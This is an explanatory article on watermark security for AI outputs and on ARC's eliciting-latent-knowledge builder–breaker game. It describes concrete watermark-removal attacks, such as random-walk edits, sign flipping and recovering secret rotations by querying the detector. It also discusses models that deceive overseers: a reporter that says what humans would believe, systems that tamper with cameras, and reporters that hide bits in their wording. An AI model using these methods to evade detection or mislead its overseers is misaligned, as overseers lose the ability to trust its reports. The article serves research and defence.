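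The failure came from the choice of parameters and the method of generating keys. The proof does not cover a fixed t = 3. The key-generation shortcut has its own proof, but only for t that grows with log n. At t = 14, the chance of identical rows is about 2⁻⁶⁹. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoored image classifiers had a similar gap between the theorem and the networks in the experiments. Christ and Gunn had not fixed concrete sizes for text, so Wang and colleagues had to choose them. Wang and colleagues also corrected an error in the 2024 formula for the largest workable t. At n = 2¹⁷ and 7.4% errors, the uncorrected formula would have allowed 19 instead of 14.

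Identical rows become extremely unlikely if key generation draws the secret checks first, across all positions, and derives the public table from them. The time to generate a key then grows with n³ instead of n². Larger values of n and t prevent recovery of the secret checks. For images, Wang and colleagues also recommend adding more random noise to each codeword and dropping the decoder that recovers a hidden message, because it forced t to stay small.

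The attack on robustness is harder to prevent, because making it take 2¹²⁸ steps requires codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits. Wang and colleagues take 32,768 tokens as the longest output of a current language model, which gives at most 2²⁰ bits even at 32 bits per token. Image generators provide about 2¹⁶ bits. For images, Wang and colleagues suggest that giving up undetectability and designing only for robustness may be more promising.

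## Can a watermark be made impossible to remove?

Pseudorandom codes tolerate an attacker who changes a limited share of the bits. But a student handing in a generated essay can edit as much of it as they like, as long as it still gets a good grade. The strongest definition of an unremovable watermark therefore puts no limit on the edits, and requires that no efficient attacker can erase the watermark without clearly lowering the quality of the output.

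Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a scheme that meets this requirement strong, and proved that under two assumptions no strong scheme exists. In their game, the attacker receives a prompt x and a watermarked response y. The attacker wins by producing a response y′ that the detector does not flag and that satisfies

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y),

where Q is a function that scores from 0 to 1 how well a response answers a prompt. The new response doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. The student wins with any other essay that would get the same grade.

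### A random walk through good essays

The attacker makes random changes and throws away the ones that do harm. This requires two things:

- The attacker can calculate Q for any response, at least up to the quality that the model itself reaches.
- The attacker has some way of changing a response at random. Each change must have at least some fixed chance of not lowering the quality, and a long enough series of acceptable changes must be able to lead from any good response to any other.

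Suppose an essay has ten places where any of four words would do equally well, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, equally good essays. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and fills it with one of the four words at random. Once the attacker has picked every place at least once, which takes about 29 steps on average, all the essays are equally likely, whichever one the attacker started from. If half of the proposed words don't fit and the attacker rejects them after checking the quality, this takes about 59 proposals on average.

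The final essay therefore doesn't depend on the watermarking key, so a sound detector rarely flags it. A detector with a 1% false positive rate misses it about 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the developer uses.

The main theorem guarantees only half this success rate, because it requires good connections only among responses of roughly median quality or better, so it may not cover an attacker who starts from a worse response. If the conditions also hold for worse responses, the success rate approaches 99%.

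### Are the assumptions realistic?

Judging an essay is usually no harder than writing one, and an attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to judge it. A small, openly available model that fills in blanked-out words is enough to make the random changes. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, but nobody can watermark such an answer either.

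Zhang and colleagues conclude that the assumption will hold wherever watermarking is possible, but this is less certain than the rest of their argument. Watermarking requires many good responses to exist, while the proof also requires that a series of acceptable changes can lead from one to another. An essay for a new tax and an essay against it may both deserve top marks, but changing one into the other a sentence at a time produces essays that contradict themselves along the way. The theorem also puts no limit on how many steps the walk needs. However, a real attacker doesn't have to reach every good essay, only to change enough of the original to remove the watermark.

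Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet. Better models will be better judges, including of images and sound. They also imagine an attacker asking for an essay whose hash (a seemingly arbitrary number calculated from the text) falls below a cut-off chosen so that only one good essay is likely to qualify. A model that complied would have no choices left in which to hide a watermark. In November 2023, models could not calculate even simple hashes. No efficient model could comply if the hash were cryptographic, because it would have to try about as many essays as there are good ones. The thought experiment therefore needs a simpler hash that a model could plan around.

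### What the attack did to existing schemes

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. They used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to write continuations of news articles, each continuation about 200 tokens long. A smaller model rewrote one short passage at a time, and another model that predicts human preferences rated the result. The detection scores below are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary text, and a score of 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate.

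| Scheme | Score before | Score after | GPT-4's preference (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens, new set for each word | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Green tokens, one fixed set | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Distortion-free sampling | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

A score of −1 in the last column would mean that GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original. Slight preferences counted as zero, so the measure could miss a small loss of quality. The smaller model could not have written articles this good itself, as GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 comparisons.

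The scores after the attack are averages, and 1.63 is barely below the cut-off, so the detector probably still flagged many individual texts at that threshold. If the walks had run long enough for the proof to apply, the average would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues stopped once the average looked unremarkable and expected longer walks to lower it further.

They also removed two image watermarks by repainting small random squares of the picture one after another. They call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the pictures.

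### Limiting how much the attacker can change

A definition can avoid the impossibility theorem by restricting what the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues call a scheme weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and they think such schemes can be useful, for example for tracing a particular picture. An attacker who wants to spread that picture gains nothing by replacing it with a different one of equal quality, so it is reasonable to limit the changes the definition allows.

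Gunn, Zhao and Song's watermark for image generators is undetectable under its assumptions, but this doesn't make it hard to remove. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses 16,384 numbers, each drawn from the standard normal distribution. The watermark sets their signs according to a codeword and leaves their sizes random. The detector runs the generator approximately backwards to recover the list, then reads the signs.

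*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can recover the list too. In its game, the attacker can look at many other watermarked lists and must make the detector miss the watermark in one list by moving that list a distance of at most ε. The baseline is an attacker who adds random noise that moves the list the same distance.

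The better attack flips the signs of the numbers closest to zero. Changing 0.05 to −0.05 corrupts one bit of the codeword, as changing 2 to −2 does, but moves the list by 0.1 instead of 4. Flipping 10% of the signs this way moves the list by about 6, while random noise has to move it by about 42 to flip as many. Lee and colleagues report reductions of up to a factor of 15. The altered list still follows the normal distribution, so the picture remains good.

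Their defence multiplies the list by a secret rotation, which the detector undoes, so the attacker can't tell which directions correspond to individual bits. Lee and colleagues proved that no efficient attacker has an advantage over random noise, provided the code also accepts everything close to a codeword.

### Access to the detector

That proof assumes the attacker never sees the detector's answers. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, point out that the public can already query Google's SynthID detector, and that other companies are planning similar services. They compare an attacker who can query the detector to one in the encryption game who can request decryptions before receiving the challenge. Their attacker submits all queries in one batch, then receives the image to attack.

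This is enough to break the rotation defence. The attacker separately adds many random noise vectors to a watermarked list, each just large enough that the detector sometimes misses the watermark, and keeps the ones that caused a miss. These lean slightly towards the hidden directions. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method for separating mixed signals, then recovers the directions.

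With 16,384 numbers, the attack used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics processors. The similarity between the recovered and true directions averaged between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and a random guess gives about 0.008. A public detector answering ten queries a second would take about 310 days to answer them all. But attackers can spread a batch of queries over many accounts, and because the rotation never changes, recovering it once exposes every image that uses it.

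Lee and Chang's replacement uses a new rotation for every image. Half of the signs carry a pseudorandom codeword that encodes a random label. The label determines the other half of the signs and a one-time rotation of that half. A permanent secret rotation then hides both halves. The detector undoes the permanent rotation, decodes the label, undoes the one-time rotation and checks the second half.

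The detector must also tolerate more errors in the first half than in the second, so that as noise grows, the second half fails first except with negligible probability. The detector's answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the permanent rotation.

Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker with one batch of queries does more than negligibly better than random noise √2 times as long as the attacker's change. The √2 allows for an attacker who works out which half of the directions belongs to one part of the scheme and puts the whole change in that half. This doubles the squared change per direction there, which matches the effect of spreading noise √2 times as long over all the directions. In a test on 100 images, with the distance limited to 30, the sign-flipping attack and random noise each removed 8% of the watermarks.

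An attacker who can choose each query after seeing the previous answer might still succeed. Lee and Chang sketch an attack in which the attacker works out the one-time rotation of a single image, then searches the remaining directions for the permanent one. They have no scheme that provably resists this, but suggest limiting the rate of queries, which hinders attackers who have to wait for each answer.

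Both image papers measure damage by distance in the list of starting numbers. Their guarantees don't cover an attacker who repaints a picture until it is far from the original but just as good.

### Watermarks in published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can avoid a watermark added during sampling by running the model with ordinary sampling code. The watermark therefore has to be in the weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) puts it in the last layer.

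A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before picking one, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Each score includes a bias, a number that is the same for every prompt. The scheme adds an independent, normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation ε to each of the n biases. The list of added numbers, Δ, is the key. Raising a token's bias by 0.5 makes that token about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose bias doesn't change.

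Someone with the key can detect the watermark in two ways. Given the weights, the detector subtracts the original biases from the suspect ones, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of Δ, and adds up the products. Given only text, it adds up the entries of Δ for the distinct tokens that appear. Tokens with raised biases appear more often in watermarked text, so the total tends to be positive.

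An attacker who could train an equally good model would not need to remove the watermark, so the definition has to limit what the attacker knows. Christ and colleagues use a game in which the attacker receives the watermarked biases and must return unwatermarked ones that are not too far from the originals, with distance used as a proxy for lost quality. They assume that, after seeing the released biases, the attacker's beliefs about the original ones form a normal distribution centred on the released ones, with standard deviation ε in each entry. Such an attacker knows how much noise the developer added but not which biases it raised or lowered.

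### Why removal takes a large change

Let v be the original biases minus the released ones, and let u be the attacker's change to the released ones. The attacker's biases then differ from the original by u − v, and Δ is −v. The detector's inner product is

(u − v) · (−v) = ‖v‖² − u · v.

The first term is about ε²n. To erase the watermark, the attacker needs u · v to be about as large. But the attacker has no information about the direction of v, so u · v is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖.

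Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the detector's threshold is half of ε²n, so the attacker must make u · v reach 25,000ε². The watermark is a change of length about 224ε. If the attacker makes a change of the same length, the standard deviation of u · v is 224ε², so success would require a deviation of 112 standard deviations. To have even a 2% chance, the attacker needs a change of length 12,500ε, which is 56 times the watermark's length. In general, removing the watermark takes a change nearly √n times as large as inserting it.

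Distance is an imperfect measure of quality. Adding 1,000 to every bias moves the biases far from their original values but leaves every probability the same, so under the definition the model counts as ruined even though its text is unchanged. The text detector isn't affected, and Christ and colleagues assume that an attacker might as well make a smaller change with the same effect.

The text-detection theorem covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases, and only text with enough distinct and unpredictable tokens. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who successfully altered other weights could use the new model to learn how to alter the biases alone, but they leave the proof to future work.

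### Do real attackers know so little?

This proof depends heavily on the assumption about the attacker's beliefs, and that assumption fails in some ordinary situations. Many language models have no biases in their last layer, which is equivalent to having biases of zero. If the original model was one of these, the attacker knows the original values exactly and can restore them by deleting the added biases. An attacker with an earlier, unwatermarked copy of the model is in a similar position.

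Ordinary text also carries information about Δ. A well-trained model predicts each token about as often as it occurs. If a token makes up one in 1,000 of ordinary text and its bias rises by 0.6, the watermarked model will predict it about 1.8 times in 1,000. A million tokens contain it about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so the discrepancy is easy to detect. When an attacker trains the model further on such text, gradient descent lowers the biases that make the model predict tokens too often. Biases for rare tokens would be harder to correct, since the text contains few examples of them.

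Watermarks of this kind affect the model's predictions on every text, so they are more vulnerable to further training than the signature-based backdoor, which ordinary data never triggers.

The experiments by Christ and colleagues used attackers closer to the one in the theorem. They watermarked two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, and asked another model to score the quality of the output out of 100. Unwatermarked text scored about 60. With ε of at least 0.5, the detector caught at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens. They then attacked the larger model by adding more random noise to the biases:

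- With noise as large as the watermark and ε of at least 0.6, the detector still caught over 80%.
- With noise twice as large, quality reached zero at ε = 1, and the detector still caught at least half.
- With noise five times as large, quality was almost zero from ε = 0.6.

Very noisy models repeat themselves, so their text has few distinct tokens for the detector to count. This partly explains why detection fell, but such repetitive text isn't useful.

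The theoretical guarantee is weak for short passages. The bound on the chance of missing a watermark is e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3, the bound is too loose to be useful until T reaches about 125, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

Random noise is a poor substitute for further training because it uses no information about language. Christ and colleagues cite one relevant result on a different kind of weight watermark. Gu and others trained models on watermarked text until the models produced the watermark themselves, and found in 2024 that fine-tuning destroyed it.

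### Unremovable but not forgeable

Robustness to edits conflicts with unforgeability, so researchers who want both have to decide how much a text can be edited before it stops counting as the model's.

The publicly detectable scheme from 2023 is only meant to survive in text very close to the original. The model writes ℓ tokens normally. The program then signs a hash of them, adds error correction, and hides the resulting bits in the text that follows. For each bit, the model generates blocks of ℓ tokens until one hashes to that bit, which takes two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back and check the signature.

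If ℓ is 8 and the encoded signature has 400 bits, one signature takes 8 + 8 × 400 = 3,208 tokens. The robustness theorem requires twice that many consecutive tokens to remain unchanged. Each hash also depends on the earlier blocks, so changing one word near the start scrambles most of the signature. Fairoze and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem as a reason to accept this weak form of robustness.

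Their definition of unforgeability is also narrower than the word suggests. It requires only that any text the detector flags share ℓ consecutive tokens with a genuine response, and ℓ is just eight in this example. A forger could copy the eight tokens, read off the genuine signature, and write a new continuation, rewording each block until its hash matches the right bit of the signature. The hash functions are public, so this is no harder for the forger than for the developer. Fairoze and colleagues note that a developer can choose a larger overlap.

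*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines which altered texts still count as the model's. It fixes a test of whether two texts are close. Except with negligible probability, the detector must flag an attacker's text if it is close to some response the attacker has seen, and must not flag it otherwise. The first requirement is robustness and the second is unforgeability. The text at the end of a long random walk no longer counts as the model's, so a detector that does not flag it is working correctly.

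The definition also protects honest people who read a model's answers and then rewrite them thoroughly. Soundness doesn't cover what they write, because they have seen text that depends on the key.

An ordinary digital signature fails if a single bit of the message changes. Lin and colleagues instead sign a property-preserving hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Comparing the fingerprints of two texts is enough to tell whether the texts are close. Their robust signature consists of the fingerprint and an ordinary signature on it. To check a text, the detector verifies the signature and then compares the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the text. The watermark divides a response into blocks, and each block carries the robust signature of the previous block.

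Showing that a text is close to the model's output can't settle every dispute, because changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses the meaning but barely changes the text. However, the detector can use the signed fingerprint and the edited text to calculate which bits differ and reconstruct the original. Someone investigating a harmful text could then see that the model had written "safe".

The guarantees have two gaps. The last block is unprotected because it carries a signature but no signature covers it, much like the forger's continuation in the 2023 scheme. The second gap is that two texts count as close only if they differ in a limited share of bits at matching positions, so an inserted word can shift everything after it and make a nearly identical block look different. An attacker could therefore remove the watermark by inserting a word early in every block. Lin and colleagues acknowledge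 that their measure of closeness misses many removal attacks, and believe a version that tolerates insertions and deletions is within reach.

For images, even defining closeness is difficult. Lin and colleagues describe a 2025 scheme by Fairoze and others that compared pictures using a neural network's summary of each one. Its designers found that an attacker could efficiently produce two pictures that look nothing alike but have nearly the same summary. The proof of unforgeability was still correct, but the scheme no longer protected against forged pictures.

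## What is the builder–breaker game for eliciting latent knowledge?

Researchers can define a break exactly for backdoors and watermarks, but not yet for some other goals in AI safety, such as getting a model to report honestly on facts that it represents internally but that humans can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had no formal definition of this goal, so they studied it through a game on paper. A builder proposes a way to train an honest model, and a breaker describes a conceivable case in which that training would produce a dishonest one.

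### The vault and the camera

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The devices can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. Its central part is the predictor, a neural network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the system takes those actions. Humans rate some predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

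The search doesn't distinguish between a diamond that is safe and one that only looks safe, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can rate as highly as one that stops the robber. The owner could install more cameras, but a more capable system might find a plan that fools those too. Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to rely on an arms race between people and their own AI system.

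If a robber is going to put a screen in front of the camera, the predictor can't reliably forecast the video without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations. Information of this kind is called latent knowledge. A second output component, the reporter, is meant to extract it by reading the predictor's internal calculations and answering questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner with a trustworthy reporter could reject every plan for which the answer is "no", even without understanding how the tampering works.

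### Two reporters that fit the same data

The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases so simple that humans are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers hard questions honestly. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, so that humans would easily notice any tampering it tried.

To test this idea, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Given the first part of the video and the actions, the predictor calculates probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. They assume the humans also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. Real neural networks are messier, but a training strategy that fails in this simple case is hard to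 trust in a complicated one.

Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the humans might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and looks up which human value covers that point. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and calculates what a human who saw them would believe.

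| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor stops the robber | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and the camera shows a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training set contains only situations like the first two, so both reporters fit it perfectly. If the humans mislabel some examples, the simulator fits better because it copies their mistakes. An owner who relied on the simulator would again have a system that searches for plans that fool humans.

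### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe each round as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works and how the humans answer questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can ask for more detail, and can argue that the case is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

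If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. Both players may leave details vague, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, as long as they could fill them in if asked.

The builder's strategy must also add only a little to the computation needed for training, and the resulting system must run about as fast and predict about as well as one trained without the strategy. An honest system that needed far more computation would not solve the problem, because somebody would probably build one without the strategy instead.

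The breaker may assume anything logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely, but the resulting failure has to be clear. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have the knowledge to answer correctly. For instance, it might correctly predict the visible effects of a theft while denying that the theft happened. Doubtful cases don't count. If an AI system assembled a strawberry atom by atom, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was really a strawberry. But if somebody secretly replaced a chair with an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

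When a good and a bad reporter have identical loss, nobody can say in advance which one training will produce. Christiano and colleagues treat the possibility of getting the bad one as reason enough to distrust the strategy, so the breaker doesn't have to show that gradient descent would find it. The builder must then show that training favours the good reporter.

They set such a strict standard for two reasons. A strategy that works on current systems might stop working soon after systems surpass humans, with little warning and little time to find another. Working on paper is also fast, since players can discard many strategies in the time it would take to test one by experiment.

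### How the game differs from a security game

Like a cryptographic adversary, the breaker knows the builder's method and needs only one case where it fails. But the game lacks three parts of a security game.

The builder–breaker game has no formal winning condition. Unlike in the encryption game, where anyone can check whether the adversary guessed the coin, the players have to agree that the model "really knew" the right answer. Christiano and colleagues offer some informal signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict well. They say that they have no definition of knowledge, that human judgment decides, and that they don't expect a formal definition before the problem is solved. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, one of ARC's researchers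 wrote that they trusted their definitions more for judging a particular counterexample than as formal statements. Informal judgment was enough at the time, since every known strategy failed in clear cases. Other researchers have since tried to formalise the problem and run experiments on real models.

The game also puts no bound on the adversary. The breaker can imagine a predictor of any size, and one far-fetched case is enough to win. When ARC opened a contest on the problem in early 2022, a reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether a counterexample would still count if it were exponentially unlikely to arise. Such a counterexample would not count in cryptography, because the definitions allow a negligible chance of failure.

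Finally, the game doesn't include a reduction to a hard problem. If the breaker gives up, the strategy has only survived every counterexample that somebody thought of, and Christiano and colleagues claim no more than that. They hope to find either a strategy that is ready for experiments or a test case that defeats every strategy and undermines the belief that a solution exists. The game therefore resembles the cycle of patching and breaking that Shoup criticised in encryption, except that the breaking happens before deployment.

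### Rounds with better training data

The builder's first revision is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans who are watching the video, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer who checks three flaws at random has only a 3% chance of catching it. A reporter that simulates an observer would therefore get most of these examples wrong, while the direct translator would get them right.

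The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that reasons as well as possible with the human Bayes net. All 100 flaws are within human understanding, so this reporter could check each one and match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that uses something absent from the human model, such as a little-known property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

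The builder could respond by having AI assistants run experiments, find arguments and teach the humans about transistors. The human operator would then use this knowledge to plan attacks. The assistants might be dishonest too, but to see whether any difficulty remains, Christiano and colleagues assume that other methods solve that problem.

The remaining difficulty is that gradient descent and scientific inquiry are different ways of learning, and either may need far less computation than the other to acquire a particular piece of knowledge. For example, training a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training a future version of AlphaFold, which only predicts the fold. The builder's computing budget might therefore run out before the assistants can teach humans everything the predictor has learned. The new bad reporter reasons as well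 as possible with the best model that humans can reach within that budget. It passes every test the humans can set, but misses any tampering that can be detected only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

To close this gap, the humans could also take their model from gradient descent. A proposed method called imitative generalization searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let humans make the best predictions. But the best net for predicting videos might not contain a variable for diamonds or robbers. Humans who adopted it could predict the video very well without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the two models divide the world into different basic things.

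One reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested penalising the predictor for using concepts that humans lack. Another replied that this breaks the budget rule, because a predictor that uses such concepts might predict better, and developers who used it would outcompete those who did not.

Christiano and colleagues think the problem may be solvable despite the mismatch. They imagine aliens handing over the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but only a few to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects, since the right match might be obvious once found. However, they can't yet say how people would recognise the right match in general.

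### Rounds with penalties

Better data never ruled out every bad reporter, so the builder can instead add a penalty on some internal feature of the reporter to the ordinary training loss. If a good and a bad reporter both answer every training question correctly, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity can favour the translator when the predictor is small, but may favour the simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, so its size depends only on that model. The translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's model, but that specification can grow with the predictor. If the simulator takes a million numbers to describe and the translator takes ten for each predictor variable it uses, the penalty favours the translator below 100,000 variables and the simulator above that. Christiano and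 colleagues illustrate the growth with a predictor that represents people as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, which makes it harder at each step to say which variables add up to a person. They admit that the example isn't very realistic, but see no obvious limit on how complicated the translation could become.

The builder can penalise computation time instead. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up a result the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on 1% of them, the translator must read 100 billion values. A simulator that needs a billion steps would be 100 times faster.

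The breaker doesn't clearly win this round, because inference can be extremely hard. For example, nobody can efficiently recover a message from its encrypted form without the key. If the training questions required difficult inference, the simulator might be slow, while the translator could reuse the predictor's work. But a question about an encrypted message would probably defeat both reporters, and it isn't clear that humans can find questions that defeat only the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones, but they don't settle whether a clever training set could overcome it.

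### The penalty on downstream variables

The builder's next penalty depends on where a reporter gets its information. The predictor calculates its variables in order, and the finished video is the last, or most "downstream". The simulator needs the video, while the translator can use variables calculated earlier. Training therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor did to produce the values the reporter reads. It also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

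Suppose the predictor works through a night at the vault hour by hour, and each hour takes one unit of computation. A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond in hour 2, and the screen tears in hour 8. The translator can stop after hour 2, so it uses 2 units. The simulator uses 8, because it has to continue until the screen tears and the humans find out.

The breaker answers with a different robber, who tampers with the camera in hour 1 so well that the humans will never notice anything, then steals the diamond in hour 5. An honest reporter has to read as far as hour 5. Another reporter might answer "yes" as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond will be safe or that the humans will believe it is safe. It can stop after hour 1, using a fifth of the computation, but its answer is wrong. If this shortcut saves computation on the training data without causing errors there,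 the penalty favours this reporter over the honest one. A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* thought that the original counterexample required some tampering in the training data, and offered a version without any such tampering.

### Penalties that compare predictors or inputs

The translator works with few predictors. For example, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables of one predictor are equal, which would be meaningless in most others. The simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with a wide range of predictors. The builder can therefore penalise reporters for working with many predictors. A bad reporter escapes this penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it doesn't. This check would add a lot of complexity if the predictor took a long time to describe, but a short description can produce an enormous model,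 as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms.

The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose someone tampers with the vault in nearly the same way on two nights, but the tampering is visible on only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only on that night is probably simulating a human. The breaker responds with a reporter that works out which checks humans can apply and gives answers that pass them all. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and could sometimes take less computation than honest translation, but they say this argument is far from conclusive.

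None of the strategies works in every case, but Christiano and colleagues thought several penalties made the bad reporter's task harder. They also thought it was no longer clear whether the problem had any fundamental obstacle. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

Readers soon joined the game in comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. One proposed comparing states of the predictor's model with those of the human model by what each predicts about future observations. The owner would then trust only predictor states that were close to a familiar human state. An ARC researcher, playing the breaker, imagined a tampered vault in which a box simulates the human model and sends the results to the camera. Every future observation would match those from a safe vault, so the measured distance would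 be zero. The reader objected that the system would be unlikely to reach such a state. The researcher replied that as the task becomes more demanding, protecting the diamond keeps getting harder but building the box does not.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which gives the rules of its contest, lists nine features of the existing counterexamples, such as a predictor that is arbitrarily larger than the human model. A proposal earned $5,000 if it worked in a case with all nine, since the breaker would then need something new to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. Novel counterexamples could also win money. Four people received a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest began.

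The Alignment Research Center warned entrants in the rules that the breaker can respond to any strategy by assuming that the model deliberately chooses whatever output gets the best score in training. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy would work anyway. The center acknowledged that the rules "aren't fully precise" and awarded prizes at its own discretion.

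*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was on ARC's board and could not accept it. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

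ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would overlap. But several families of proposals led to counterexamples that were not in the original report.

Some entrants proposed recognising the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a simulator that training had obfuscated, so that nobody could adapt it to predict humans or see the resemblance. ARC cited indistinguishability obfuscation, the cryptographic tool that also defeats the defender in the defendability game. A reader objected that real obfuscation is hopelessly inefficient, citing a 2017 attempt in which a program that only checks whether 32 inputs are all 1 took up 11.6 gigabytes. The reply was that obfuscation should only multiply the simulator's computation by a fixed factor, while the rules allow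 the translator to use more computation by any factor.

Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal calculations. A reporter can cheat by hiding information in its wording. If it can phrase each of 20 answers in two ways, it can pass on 20 bits, whether or not the answers are true. Stronger entries limited the choice of wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these, ARC imagined a reporter that encodes information in details that humans can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave these entries prizes because it considered this assumption substantially more pessimistic than its earlier ones.

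Another group of proposals would penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers during training when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, in a series of robberies, a fake screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answers barely change across the series, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to the list and a large change to the world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly too.

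Another idea was to train a series of gradually improving predictors and adjust the reporter slightly for each one. The first predictor might be simple enough that training would produce a direct translator, and each small adjustment might then preserve honesty. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts using a new method of prediction, which at first has very little influence on the result. Translating the new method honestly could require a much more complex reporter, so it would be simpler to add a human simulator for that part and keep the honest translator for the rest.

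In discussing the results, ARC's researchers wrote that they had mostly ruled out a simple trick for solving the problem but had not found a core obstruction. One of them put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three.

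## Has the latent-knowledge problem been given a formal definition?

Nobody has formally defined what it means for a model to know something that it doesn't report. Since 2021 ARC has tried to avoid needing a definition by asking why a model produces an output instead of asking what the model knows. This has led to several precise statements about explanations, but none defines latent knowledge. Other researchers have planted hidden knowledge in models before experimenting on them, so that they could score the results.

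### Asking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose the vault's owner has records of many ordinary nights on which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. The predictor forecast a very specific pattern of pixels for those nights, and something in its calculations must explain the pattern. For example, the predictor might calculate that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. ARC calls this explanation the normal reason.

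When the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond on a new night, the owner checks whether the normal reason still applies, which is that the diamond's atoms stayed put. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture looks the same, but that reason no longer applies. ARC calls this check mechanistic anomaly detection because it looks for unusual mechanisms inside the model, which even ordinary-looking inputs can trigger.

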